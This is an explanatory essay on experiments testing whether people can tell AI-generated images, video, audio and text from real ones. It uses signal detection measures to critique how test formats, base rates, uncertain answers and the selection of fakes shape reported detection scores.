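# Experiments on spotting synthetic media and what they show about deception risk

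## What the experiments measure

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that AI has made or substantially altered. The best-known kind is the deepfake, which shows a real or invented person saying or doing something that did not happen. Since the word "deepfake" appeared in 2017, psychologists and computer scientists have run many experiments on how well people can tell synthetic items from real ones. People often quote the scores as evidence of how easily AI could deceive the public, but whether the scores support such conclusions depends on what participants do in the experiments.

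Participants usually see a series of faces on a web page and click "real" or "AI" for each one. After about twenty faces, the researchers calculate the share of correct answers. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested 1,664 people this way. Each person judged ten photographs and ten AI portraits, drawn at random from a pool of 210. A small cross appeared for one second before each portrait, and participants could take as long as they liked to answer. They were told whether they were right during four practice rounds but not during the test itself, so they couldn't learn from feedback as they went.

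Video tests run much the same way. In *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes*, Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024) showed people 100 silent twelve-second clips, each with one face, and told them after every answer whether it was correct. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) reviewed 40 studies in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* and found that the most common format was to show one item at a time and ask directly whether it was fake. The other studies used rating scales, open questions, or a real and a fake item side by side. Average scores range from near chance to 85%, the average for Kim and Kim's participants.

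### Quizzes and survey experiments

Many of these tests are online quizzes, and a quiz alone is not strictly an experiment. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to two or more conditions, according to *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from EGAP, a network of political researchers. Any difference between the groups' answers, beyond random noise, is then caused by the conditions.

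In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,093 people in the UK through a company that supplies survey participants and split them at random into three groups. One group watched five genuine clips of the actor Tom Cruise. Another watched four of those clips and a deepfake of him. The third watched the same clips as the second, but first read an explanation of deepfakes and a warning that at least one of the five was fake. Random assignment let the researchers attribute differences between the groups to the deepfake or the warning.

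Kim and Kim's test had no such groups. People found it through online communities and shared links, took it unpaid, and received a playful title for their score. Computer users scored 3.65 percentage points higher than phone users, but participants chose their own device, so the gap may come from the screen or from differences between the people who use each. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) also used an open web quiz, with 20 images to sort. Such quizzes measure how well their players did, but they are a poor guide to the general public because people who enjoy spotting AI faces are more likely to play.

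Random assignment does not fix the problem of relying on volunteers, since paid survey panels consist of volunteers too. EGAP also warns in its guide that a result may not hold outside the survey. It cites a Brazilian project on voters and corrupt politicians, in which a survey experiment and a field experiment in the same setting produced very different results.

### Two ways of being wrong

A participant can miss a fake or call a real item fake. The share of correct answers does not distinguish these errors, so researchers record two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of fakes that the participant called fake, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of real items called fake. When half the items are fake, the share of correct answers is the average of H and 1 − F, so many pairs of H and F give the same share.

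Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, gives a way to pull the pair apart. Suppose that every item gives the viewer some impression of fakeness, weak or strong. Fakes give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary, and some real photographs look odder than some fakes. The viewer answers "fake" whenever the impression passes a certain level, and that level is the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impression from fakes and the average impression from real items. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

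d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell fakes from real items. A criterion of 0 means no bias towards either answer, a positive criterion means a bias towards "real", and a negative one means a bias towards "fake". Some papers leave out the minus sign in the criterion's formula, which reverses these meanings, so the sign convention should be checked before comparing two papers.

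Two invented participants, Ana and Ben, each judge 50 fake and 50 real faces. Ana is as ready to say "fake" as "real". Ben calls nearly every face real and says "fake" only when one looks plainly wrong to him.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes called fake | 30 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Real faces called fake | 20 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Share correct | 60% | 60% |
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.40 | 0.02 |
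| d′ | 0.51 | 1.28 |
| Criterion | 0 | 1.41 |

Ana and Ben both score 60%, but Ben separates fakes from real faces much better. With a neutral criterion and the same d′, he would score about 74%. When he says "fake", he is right 11 times out of 12. But he lets 39 fakes through and Ana lets through only 20, so someone worried about fraud might well prefer Ana. People can also have the same d′ but different accuracy. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two people who score 84% and 74% on a memory test, though both have a d′ of 2.0, because their criteria differ.

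Ben's d′ depends heavily on a single real face. If he had called two real faces fake instead of one, it would have dropped to 0.98, and if he had called none fake, F would be 0 and z(0) has no finite value. Researchers avoid this problem by adding a small amount to the counts, as Josephs and colleagues did. But in a test with ten fakes and ten real items, a good player will often produce a rate of exactly 0 or 1, and the correction then strongly affects d′. The formulas also assume that impressions from fakes and from real items follow bell curves of equal width. Yes-or-no answers cannot test this assumption, as Stanislaw and Todorov point out, so researchers need graded ratings to check it.

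d′ and the criterion are especially useful for testing whether training works. A lesson on deepfakes might raise the hit rate merely by making people suspicious of everything. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026), analysts' d′ rose by 0.36 after training, while their criterion moved only 0.12 towards "AI", a shift too small to distinguish from chance. The share of correct answers could not have shown that the analysts had become better at telling real images from AI-generated ones, rather than just more suspicious.

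### What participants know beforehand

The base rate is the share of items that are fake, in a test or in daily life. Most tests set it at half. A person who answers "real" every time scores 50% on such a test and 80% on one where a fifth of the items are fake, as in one of the versions that Josephs and colleagues ran, with a d′ of 0 both times. (Rarity may also change how people look, which is a separate matter.)

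Priming means alerting participants, through instructions, warnings or the question itself, that fakes may be present. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested people on images of legal evidence and told them at the outset that some might be AI-generated. Participants would have been primed even without the announcement, since a button marked "Synthetic" also signals that fakes may be present.

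An unprompted design tests whether people notice a fake without being told to look for one. Lewis and colleagues used this design with their two unwarned groups, asking them after the clips only whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. The group that saw no deepfake is an essential comparison because people also notice odd things in genuine videos.

### Detection is not the opposite of deception

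Detection means judging correctly that an item is AI-made. Deception means coming to hold a false belief because of an item or message, whether or not the person noticed where it came from. Missing a fake and being deceived often go together, but either can happen without the other.

People can reject a fake's message without recognizing that it is fake. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted a recording in which Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan, seemed to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Sudanese fact-checkers found that it was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined the replies and found that only 10.3% of comments mentioned AI, though some people may have suspected it without saying so. Most commenters still distrusted the post, largely because of who had posted it and how it fit their own politics. Some thought the recording was genuine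 but disputed the story attached to it.

The opposite case is a viewer who knows that AI made the message and believes it anyway. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), research so far has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. That evidence concerns arguments and probably does not carry over to every deepfake. The merits of an argument for a tax cut do not depend on who wrote it, but a recording of a bribe is evidence only if it is real, so noticing that it is fake should remove most of its force.

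Some experiments use synthetic media whose message contains nothing false. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) showed participants a lesson about viruses in which they had replaced the presenter's face, voice or both with synthetic ones. Viewers who didn't notice were misled about the presenter but not about viruses. Wegmann and colleagues asked participants how credible the message was and, separately, whether anyone had digitally altered the video, and tested what they had learned. The deepfake versions lowered credibility but had little effect on learning.

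Researchers do not always separate detection from belief. Somoray and colleagues' review treats a question about whether Barack Obama had really insulted Donald Trump in the way a deepfake showed as a measure of detection. This question is about belief, and a viewer could answer it correctly from knowing how Obama usually behaves, without noticing anything wrong with the video.

### From meeting an item to acting on it

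For a fake to do harm through its message, a person normally has to meet it, attend to it, take it for genuine, believe its message, and act, in that order. According to The Communication Initiative's summary of his work, the psychologist William McGuire divided persuasion into twelve steps, beginning with exposure and attention. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) describes a similar sequence from the propagandist's side, starting with building a model and getting access to it, then spreading the content, and ending with people forming beliefs. The five steps listed first are enough to show where a real-or-fake test fits.

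| Step | In daily life | In a real-or-fake test |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the item | It may never reach the person | The researcher puts it on the screen |
| Attends to it | The person may scroll past | The task demands a look |
| Takes it for genuine | Often without asking | The participant answers a direct question |
| Believes its message | Depends on the source and on prior views | Nobody asks |
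| Acts | Pays, shares, votes, or does nothing | Nobody asks |

The test guarantees the first two steps. Lewis and colleagues required participants to pass an attention check, and Josephs and colleagues replaced anyone who failed three or more checks. These are sound precautions for measuring perception, but they remove people who would have missed the item in a feed.

Outside the laboratory, people assigned to receive persuasive content may never see it. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers instructed chatbots to argue for or against a universal basic income during ordinary conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the people assigned to these chatbots had encountered the subject. The researchers then changed the platform to bring it up more often, but after eight weeks 40% still had not encountered it. That figure does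 not apply to deepfakes, because a chatbot needs an opening in the conversation to raise its subject, while a video in a feed or a phone call does not. Experiments on deepfakes outside the laboratory still need to measure exposure instead of assuming it.

Changes in belief are an unreliable guide to changes in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 versions of a persuasive AI conversation and found that the versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. A second study compared eight persuasion strategies and also found no reliable link (a correlation of 0.18), though eight data points are too few to rule out a moderate one.

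A real-or-fake score measures only whether people take an item for genuine, which is one step in deception. A low score does not show that people would believe the message or act on it. People can also be persuaded by something they know to be synthetic, so a high score does not show that they are safe. Little research follows the whole chain from creating an item to its effects. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert survey of the evidence, found strong evidence that AI can create synthetic content for deception but little about the later stages, which it attributed to gaps in research rather than proof that campaigns using it fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still describes the evidence on real-world effectiveness as limited.

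Even for the third step, the experiment matches everyday conditions only loosely. Kim and Kim's participants viewed each portrait on its own, with no time limit and two buttons that prompted them to consider whether the face was real. People scrolling through their phones mostly assume a face is real unless something makes them suspect otherwise.

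## Forced-choice tests and their answer format

A forced-choice test makes people pick an answer for every item, usually "real" or "fake". Researchers have run so many of these tests that others now average the scores, and readers can easily take an average close to 50% as proof that people are guessing.

### The pooled scores

*As good as chance*, a 2024 meta-analysis, combines the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. On average, people answered correctly 55.5% of the time.

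| Medium | Share correct | Interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% | 15 |
| All | 55.5% | 48.9–62.1% | 67 |

The interval is the range in which the true average plausibly lies. *As good as chance* describes detection as "consistently at chance level" because every interval in the table includes 50%, but the intervals don't establish this. An interval from 48.9% to 62.1% also includes 60%, so the data are compatible with people doing moderately well. The interval also concerns the average of very different tests, and the result on any one test can be far from that average. If people score 80% on one test and 30% on another, the average is 55%, though nobody was guessing on either.

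The tests do seem to differ about that much. With tens of thousands of participants, the interval would be about one point wide if every study had measured the same thing. It is 13 points wide, so nearly all of that comes from differences between studies. If the 67 results count equally and are independent, which is only roughly right, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of around 25 percentage points across results. Audio is the extreme case. It has the highest average but only eight results, and its interval runs from people being wrong most of the time to being right five times out of six.

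Psychologists and computer scientists at the University of Florida (2026) found that participants did no better than chance at telling real from fake pictures of faces, but were right about two-thirds of the time with videos.

*As good as chance* also reports an odds ratio of 0.64 and describes it as a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake, which would be worse than tossing a coin. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 39% chance is odds of 0.64 (0.39 ÷ 0.61). An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, so 0.64 corresponds to a 39% chance only if the second odds are 1, as in a coin toss.

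Catching 39% of fakes can still be better than chance. If half the items are fake and people score 55.5% overall, they must recognize about 72% of the real items. They then say "fake" to 39% of the fakes and 28% of the real items, so they can tell the two apart slightly but lean towards "real". The ratio of 0.64 might instead compare the odds of being right about a fake with the odds of being right about a real item. In that case, 0.64 and 55.5% fit people who catch about 50% of fakes and recognize 61% of real items. Under either reading, people lean towards "real" and do slightly better than chance.

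Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of still pictures of faces, with 13,197 participants. Average accuracy was 56.1%, and they concluded that people perform above chance. *As good as chance* did not reach that conclusion, although its average was only half a point lower. Participants were more accurate on real faces than on fake ones. Accuracy also varied a great deal between studies, depending partly on the year of publication, the type of deepfake and the way participants gave their answers.

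Somoray and colleagues did not pool the results of their 40 studies because they judged the designs and measures too different for a meta-analysis. Some researchers reported the share of correct answers, some a rating out of seven, and some a statistic from machine learning. When researchers asked directly whether an item was fake, average accuracy ranged from 57.6% to 75.4%. The review is narrower than *As good as chance* because it left out faces of people who don't exist and its search ended in December 2023.

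Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, mostly about text, and did not pool them either. Of 34 accuracy estimates, eight were clearly above 50% and one was clearly below. Ramos concludes that people in general do not reliably beat chance. But he calculated each interval from the number of judges and ignored how many items each judged, which makes small studies look less certain than they may be. With 20 judges, a score of 60% has an interval of about 39% to 78%. One study he lists as finding no clear ability had six judges, who scored 67% at telling AI-written half-marathon training plans from human ones. Six judges are too few to show whether people can tell the difference, so this result is not evidence that people guess.

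### A test modelled on a news feed

An average near 50% can also hide a pattern within a single study. Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, tested 1,276 people from North America, recruited through the paid survey website Prolific and matched to the US population by age and sex. One group judged 96 images and 48 clips, and another judged a different set of 48 clips. The images showed faces, animals, food and landscapes, and each clip showed a person speaking for five or six seconds. All the synthetic items came from tools publicly available before 2024. The researchers explained what synthetic media were before the test, so participants knew what to look for.

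Overall, participants were right 51.2% of the time. They scored 49.4% on images, 50.7% on silent video, 53.7% on audio and 54.5% on video with sound. These scores are all close to 50%, but the scores for real and synthetic items are far apart: participants were right about 64.6% of the authentic items and only 38.8% of the synthetic ones. The hit rate is therefore 0.388, and the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.646 = 0.354. The formulas for sensitivity and criterion then give:

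d′ = z(0.388) − z(0.354) = −0.285 + 0.375 = 0.09

criterion = −½ [−0.285 − 0.375] = 0.33

A d′ of 0.09 means that participants could barely tell synthetic items from real ones. They answered "synthetic" to 39% of the synthetic items and 35% of the real ones. The positive criterion means that they leaned towards answering "real", which the average accuracy of 51.2% does not show.

With their d′ unchanged and no leaning, Cooke and colleagues' participants would have scored about 52%, so the leaning wasn't masking skill as it was for Ben, who scored only 60% despite a d′ of 1.28. But the participants would have missed about 48% of the synthetic items instead of 61%. When people can hardly tell fakes from real items, the leaning has almost no effect on their overall score, but it largely determines how many fakes they miss.

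These two values are approximate because they pool all participants and all items, including clips with a different answer format. Participants chose between two answers for images, audio and silent video, but among four for video with sound: everything authentic, only the picture synthetic, only the sound synthetic, or both synthetic. A random guess among four answers is exactly right 25% of the time. If any of the three "synthetic" answers counts as correct for a synthetic clip, random guessing is right for 75% of the synthetic clips and 25% of the real ones. Under either scoring rule, 50% is not the natural benchmark for the 54.5% that participants scored on these clips.

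In one of their main comparisons, Cooke and colleagues showed the same 30 clips to one group with sound and to another without. Participants scored 55.9% with sound and 50.7% without, a difference the researchers attribute to the sound. Sound may have helped, since people could listen for odd speech as well as look for odd lip movements. But the group with sound also had four answers to choose from, while the other group had two, so the gain could come partly from the format.

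Other differences were small. Participants did slightly better on clips in a language they spoke fluently (54.5%) than on clips in a foreign one (51.3%). Older people did worse than younger people, especially on clips with sound. People who called themselves highly familiar with synthetic media scored 51.9%, and those who called themselves unfamiliar scored 51.1%.

Cooke and colleagues wanted the test to resemble a social media feed. They asked participants to scroll through the items at their normal browsing speed and reminded them a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. They did not tell participants how many items were synthetic or whether their answers were correct. According to the version of *As Good as a Coin Toss* published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2025, the researchers deliberately left out captions, likes and shares, other people's comments, and any chance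 to check a source, so that participants would have to rely on their eyes and ears.

The test therefore copies the look and pace of a feed but leaves out the information people use to decide what to trust. Cooke and colleagues suggest that their results apply best to platforms where posts come with little context or where people scroll without thinking critically. The comparison to posts with little context seems reasonable because the test has no captions, but people who scroll uncritically are not asked whether each post is authentic, as the test's participants are.

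### Two recent tests

Microsoft has run a much bigger test as an online game, the "Real or Not Quiz". Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 players around the world, or about 23 images per player. The players were right 62% of the time. With so many answers, random error is negligible, but the players were volunteers, like those of other open web quizzes. Like Cooke and colleagues' 51.2%, the 62% does not show how many errors were fakes taken for real and how many were real photographs taken for fakes.

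Players did best on human portraits and struggled with natural and urban landscapes. Cooke and colleagues found the reverse, with 46.6% correct on faces and 54.7% on landscapes. The results probably differ because the studies used different pictures, not because the public got better at faces and worse at landscapes between them.

For video, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips and asked after each one whether it was real or AI-generated. Half the clips were real, and the rest came in equal numbers from three techniques: making a video from a written description, animating a still image, and "outpainting", which extends real footage beyond the edges of its frame. Participants could replay a clip as often as they liked, and nobody told them how many were AI-generated. They were right 60% of the time on average.

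Accuracy depended heavily on the technique. Participants identified 79% of the animated stills, 49% of the outpainted clips and 43% of the clips made from text. They recognized 64% of the real clips. Across the three techniques, they called about 57% of the AI clips "AI-generated", compared with 36% of the real clips. That gives a d′ of about 0.53 and a criterion of about 0.09, a very slight leaning towards "real". These totals do not support Sarfraz and colleagues' conclusion that people have a consistent bias towards assuming that videos are synthetic. That bias appears only in scenes of nature, where participants took about half of the real clips for AI. Each combination of technique and subject had two clips, so one unusual clip could shift a result considerably.

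### Other ways of asking

Some researchers show a fake and a real item side by side and ask which is the fake. Psychologists often reserve the name "two-alternative forced choice" for this design. A leaning towards "real" can't lower the score, because participants know exactly one item is fake. Somoray and colleagues describe a study of manipulated faces in which people scored 69.9% when they saw items one at a time and 75.4% when they saw pairs.

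Signal detection theory predicts a higher score on pairs than on single items, even if people are no better at telling real from fake. If viewers don't favor either answer, the share correct on single items is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of d′/2. On pairs it is the area to the left of d′/√2, because the viewer has two impressions to compare. A score of 69.9% on single items implies a d′ of about 1.04, which predicts about 77% on pairs. The actual score was slightly lower, so there is no sign that the pairs made people better at spotting fakes. Pairs are also rare in daily life, since someone who receives a fake video of their bank manager doesn't receive a genuine one with it.

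A test can also ask people how confident they are. For *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China in 2022. Each person rated about 30 recordings, pictures or news texts, half of them AI-made, from −3 ("definitely non-human") to +3 ("definitely human"), with 0 for "unsure". In every country and for every medium, people placed most items on the human side of the scale. Americans placed 74% of the human recordings and 72% of the machine-made ones there.

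Ratings contain more information than a two-button choice because they distinguish +1 from +3. Researchers can draw the line between "human" and "machine" at different points on the scale and see how hits and false alarms change, which helps them separate sensitivity from the criterion. But they often convert the ratings back into a share of correct answers, which requires deciding how to treat "unsure". Frank and colleagues report 50.6% accuracy for Americans on audio, almost exactly the result of counting every rating outside the human side as "machine". Unless hardly anyone chose 0 ("unsure"), they seem to have counted those ratings as "machine" or left them out.

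Ratings are also hard to compare with percentages. In one study in Somoray and colleagues' review, people rated a deepfake's authenticity at 3.70 out of 7 and a genuine video's at 4.18. Viewers as a group trusted the deepfake less, but the gap can't be converted into a number of people fooled.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, let people answer "uncertain" as well as "real" or "generated". They collected real footage of wars, disasters and other crises, and used nine AI video generators to continue each clip from its first frame. Twenty reviewers then labelled the videos without knowing where each came from. They labelled 60.3% of the generated videos "generated", 33.9% "real" and 5.8% "uncertain". They labelled 22.8% of the real videos "generated", 71.9% "real" and 5.3% "uncertain".

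The reviewers seldom used the "uncertain" option, and they used it almost as often for real videos as for fakes. Their d′ stays at about 1 whether "uncertain" answers are counted as misses, dropped, or split evenly between the other two answers. But the reviewers labelled well over 2,000 videos each on average, so they probably became more practised and more decisive than ordinary viewers.

A test can also avoid the words "real" and "fake". In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026) showed 24 people a short video introducing a person, such as Barack Obama. They then played silent clips and asked after each one whether the speaker was that person. Half of the 104 clips were genuine, and the rest were mostly deepfakes, with some real footage of look-alikes. The researchers did not mention deepfakes beforehand. They counted "yes" as accepting a clip as authentic and "no"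 as rejecting it.

Participants accepted 26.7% of the clips they should have rejected, or 29.6% excluding the look-alikes, which rarely fooled them. They rejected 13.3% of the genuine clips, also excluding look-alikes. These last two rates give a d′ of about 1.65. Overall accuracy was 78.5%, which is surprising given the paper's title, *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*. The title better fits the other half of the study, in which brain recordings and eye tracking showed no significant difference between people watching real videos and people watching deepfakes.

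The identity question suits a threat model (an explicit account of who would deceive whom, and how) in which someone impersonates a known person. An impersonator needs the victim to accept that the video shows Obama, which the victim can do without considering whether AI made it. But a "no" doesn't show that the participant detected AI, because the face may have looked wrong in the way a look-alike's would.

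The results for famous people also show why both kinds of error matter with this question. Participants accepted 31.9% of the deepfakes of well-known people and 20.4% of the deepfakes of people they had just been introduced to, and Arisoy and colleagues conclude that familiarity offered no protection. But participants also accepted more of the genuine clips of well-known people (90.4% against 71.8%). They were better at telling fakes from genuine clips when they knew the person (d′ was about 1.77 for familiar faces and 1.40 for unfamiliar ones), but they were also readier to accept a clip of that person as genuine.

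The table below compares whole-group percentages from four of these tests. For Liang and colleagues, an "uncertain" answer counts as not calling the video fake.

| Test | Answers | Fakes called fake | Real items called fake | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke and colleagues | Two, or four for video with sound | 38.8% | 35.4% | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Real or AI-generated | 57% | 36% | 0.53 | 0.09 |
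| Liang and colleagues | Real, uncertain or generated | 60.3% | 22.8% | 1.01 | 0.24 |
| Arisoy and colleagues, without look-alikes | Is this the named person? | 70.4% | 13.3% | 1.65 | 0.29 |

All four criteria are positive, so participants leaned towards "real" in each format, though only slightly in Sarfraz and colleagues' test. The table is not evidence that one format makes people better at detection than another, because the four tests also used different fakes and different people. Measuring the effect of format would require randomly assigning people to different formats with the same items.

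### People with no opinion

In daily life, someone who has no idea whether a picture is real can ignore it. A forced-choice test requires them to answer anyway, and it records a guess the same way as a confident answer. If 50% of participants answer correctly, they may all have been guessing, or half may have been sure of the right answer and half sure of the wrong one. The second case carries a greater risk of deception, because people who are sure that a fake is genuine are more likely to act on it than people who have no idea.

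Leaving out an "uncertain" option can change a test's results substantially. One study in Somoray and colleagues' review asked participants whether Obama had really insulted Trump. The deepfake deceived 16% of them, 50.8% were not deceived, and 33.2% were uncertain. If the uncertain participants had been forced to answer and had split evenly, the share deceived would have risen to about 33%. The same thing can happen when a test offers only a "real" and a "fake" button.

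People who are guessing may not split evenly between the two answers. Those who lean towards "real" will probably click "real" when they have no idea, which increases the number of missed fakes. A reader can easily assume that every missed fake means a person believed it.

Dropping uncertain answers causes a different problem. In another study in the review, the researchers excluded the 14% of answers that were "no idea", so the score covers only the cases in which people had an opinion. It will usually overstate how well people do on everything they see, because the hardest items are likely to produce the most "no idea" answers.

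Most judgements in a forced-choice test probably rest on a weak impression, as signal detection theory assumes, and then no particular share of the answers is pure guesswork. Correcting a score for guessing assumes instead that people either recognize an item for certain or guess at random. Under that assumption, a score of 55.5% would mean that people recognized 11% of the items, because 11% plus half of the remaining 89% is 55.5%. The 62% in Microsoft's quiz would mean that they recognized 24%.

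### Reasons to force an answer

Forced choice still has advantages. People who say they have no idea may be right more often than chance when they have to choose, and a test that lets them abstain would miss that ability. People also differ in how unsure they must be before they will say so. If a test has an "uncertain" button, two equally skilled groups could get different scores because one is more cautious. About 5% of answers were "uncertain" in Liang and colleagues' test and a third in the Obama study, so scores from tests that allow this answer are hard to compare.

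Forced choice also isolates perception. Cooke and colleagues removed captions and comments to test how much people can tell from the image or sound alone. If people can't tell a synthetic voice from a real one when they are listening for it, they are unlikely to do so by ear alone during a busy day. This argument applies only to perception, because people can reject a fake's message without noticing that it is fake.

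A fixed question is most useful for comparisons within a test. Sarfraz and colleagues' participants identified 79% of the animated stills and 43% of the clips made from text. Since the same people answered the same question about both, the difference must come from the clips. Liang and colleagues compared nine generators in the same way. Their reviewers recognized 75.8% of the videos from OmniWeaving, the easiest to spot, and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0, the hardest. The reviewers could also answer "uncertain", but they had that option for every generator. These differences are much better evidence than the overall scores, which depend on how many clips of each kind the researchers included.

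Comparisons over time also need a constant format. If researchers ask the same question every year, with the same proportion of real and fake items, a falling score means that the fakes have improved or that people have got worse at spotting them. The fakes have to be new each time as well. In tests where half the images were real, Frank and colleagues' participants scored between 46% and 50% in 2022, and Cooke and colleagues' scored 49.4% with synthetic images that dated from before 2024. These similar scores reveal little about how people would do with newer images, because the synthetic faces in both studies came from generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator.

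## How the choice of fakes and real items affects the scores

Participants correctly judged 46.6% of the faces in Cooke and colleagues' test and 85.2% in Kim and Kim's. The gap may come partly from the participants, since Kim and Kim relied on volunteers and Cooke and colleagues did not, and partly from the faces. Cooke and colleagues' synthetic faces came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), while Kim and Kim's came from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, general-purpose generators available in July 2025.

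### A test of 599 images

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, studied what makes an item hard to judge. Diffusion models generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The researchers put 450 images from three of these models (Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion) on a public website with 149 real photographs. Over seven months in 2024, including a follow-up phase with other images, they collected 749,828 answers from 50,444 participants.

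The researchers started from real photographs, checked who had taken and published each one, and wrote prompts for similar scenes. They generated more than 3,000 images and kept the 450 that did not look AI-made at first glance.

Participants correctly identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the real ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.35 and almost no bias toward answering "AI" or "real". Accuracy on individual images ranged from 32% to 99% for AI images and from 28% to 92% for real ones. Before calculating the averages, the researchers dropped 68 AI images and four real ones that participants identified correctly more than 90% of the time, because they wanted to study doubtful cases. If they had kept the 68 AI images, the average for AI images would have been at least 78%.

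The type of scene made a modest difference:

| Scene | AI images identified | Real images identified |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 72.7% | 71.1% |
| One person, full figure | 77.2% | 75.5% |
| Posed group | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Candid group | 73.4% | 74.8% |

Kamali and colleagues conclude that accuracy rises with the complexity of the scene. The table only partly supports this, since AI images of candid groups, the most complex scenes, were nearly as hard to identify as AI portraits. Portraits do seem hard to judge. They often have a blurred background and a simple pose, so the generator has few chances to make a visible mistake, and photographers often retouch real ones.

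The researchers also sorted the visible mistakes, or artifacts, into five types: anatomical (such as extra fingers), stylistic (such as waxy skin), functional (objects that could not work, such as a guitar with slack strings), violations of physics (such as shadows that fall in different directions), and scenes that don't fit the culture they depict. They labelled the 218 AI images with accuracy below 80% and found almost the same average for images with anatomical (65.0%), stylistic (64.9%) and functional (64.1%) mistakes. But about a third of the images with functional mistakes scored between 40% and 60%, compared with just over a fifth for anatomical and for stylistic mistakes. People were right only 54% of the time about a picture with a lopsided tennis racket. Participants may not have been looking at the objects, since 61% of the comments explaining their answers mentioned anatomy and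 21% mentioned functional mistakes.

After a participant's first five images, the website randomly chose how long to show each image. Accuracy on both AI and real images was 72% after one second and about 77% after five. It then levelled off for real images, but rose to 82% for AI images after 20 seconds. More time helps when there is a mistake to find. Accuracy on one AI image rose from 27% after one second to 70% after 20.

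### What selection adds

In the follow-up phase, Kamali and colleagues measured how much their selection of images had lowered the scores. They took 39 of the 450 chosen images, ranging from easy to hard, and generated at least 11 new images from each one's prompt. They showed participants all 482 new images. The chosen images were harder to identify than 84% of the new ones.

For one Stable Diffusion prompt, participants were right 37% of the time about the image the researchers had originally chosen. For the 12 new images from the same prompt, accuracy ranged from 42% on the most convincing to 83% on the least convincing, with a median of 59%.

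Kamali and colleagues compared people's accuracy on the images they had chosen with accuracy on unselected images from the same prompts, grouping the results by how hard the chosen image had been. Where accuracy on the chosen image was between 30% and 50%, people did 31 percentage points better on the unselected images. The difference was 23 points for chosen images between 50% and 60%, and 4 points for those above 80%. Part of this pattern would appear even if the researchers couldn't judge realism, because they grouped the 39 images by how participants had already done on them. An image that fooled most people is probably one of the best its prompt can produce, so new images from that prompt will usually be worse. The 31-point difference therefore reflects the gap between an unusually good fake and an average one, not only how well researchers can choose.

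The prompt also affected the scores. A prompt for a portrait of a blond American lecturer repeatedly produced images that people took for photographs, while one for a family photo with an astronaut and two toddlers repeatedly produced obvious fakes.

### Three studies of one collection

Facebook released a collection of 104,500 deepfake videos, along with the 23,654 originals, for a contest to write detection programs. The clips last ten seconds and show unknown actors making uncontroversial statements. At least three groups of researchers tested people on videos from the collection, and they reached different conclusions.

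In the first experiment in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021), people saw 56 pairs of videos, each with a deepfake and its original, and picked the deepfake. On half the pairs, more than 83% of people were right, and on three pairs fewer than half were. In another experiment, people judged single clips, 50 of them drawn at random from the contest's test set and four showing Vladimir Putin or Kim Jong-un. The website told them that half were fake, and they moved a slider to show how confident they were. On the 50 clips, paid participants were right 66% of the time and volunteers 69%. This small gap suggests that using volunteers explains little of the difference between Kim and Kim's 85.2% and Cooke and colleagues' 46.6%.

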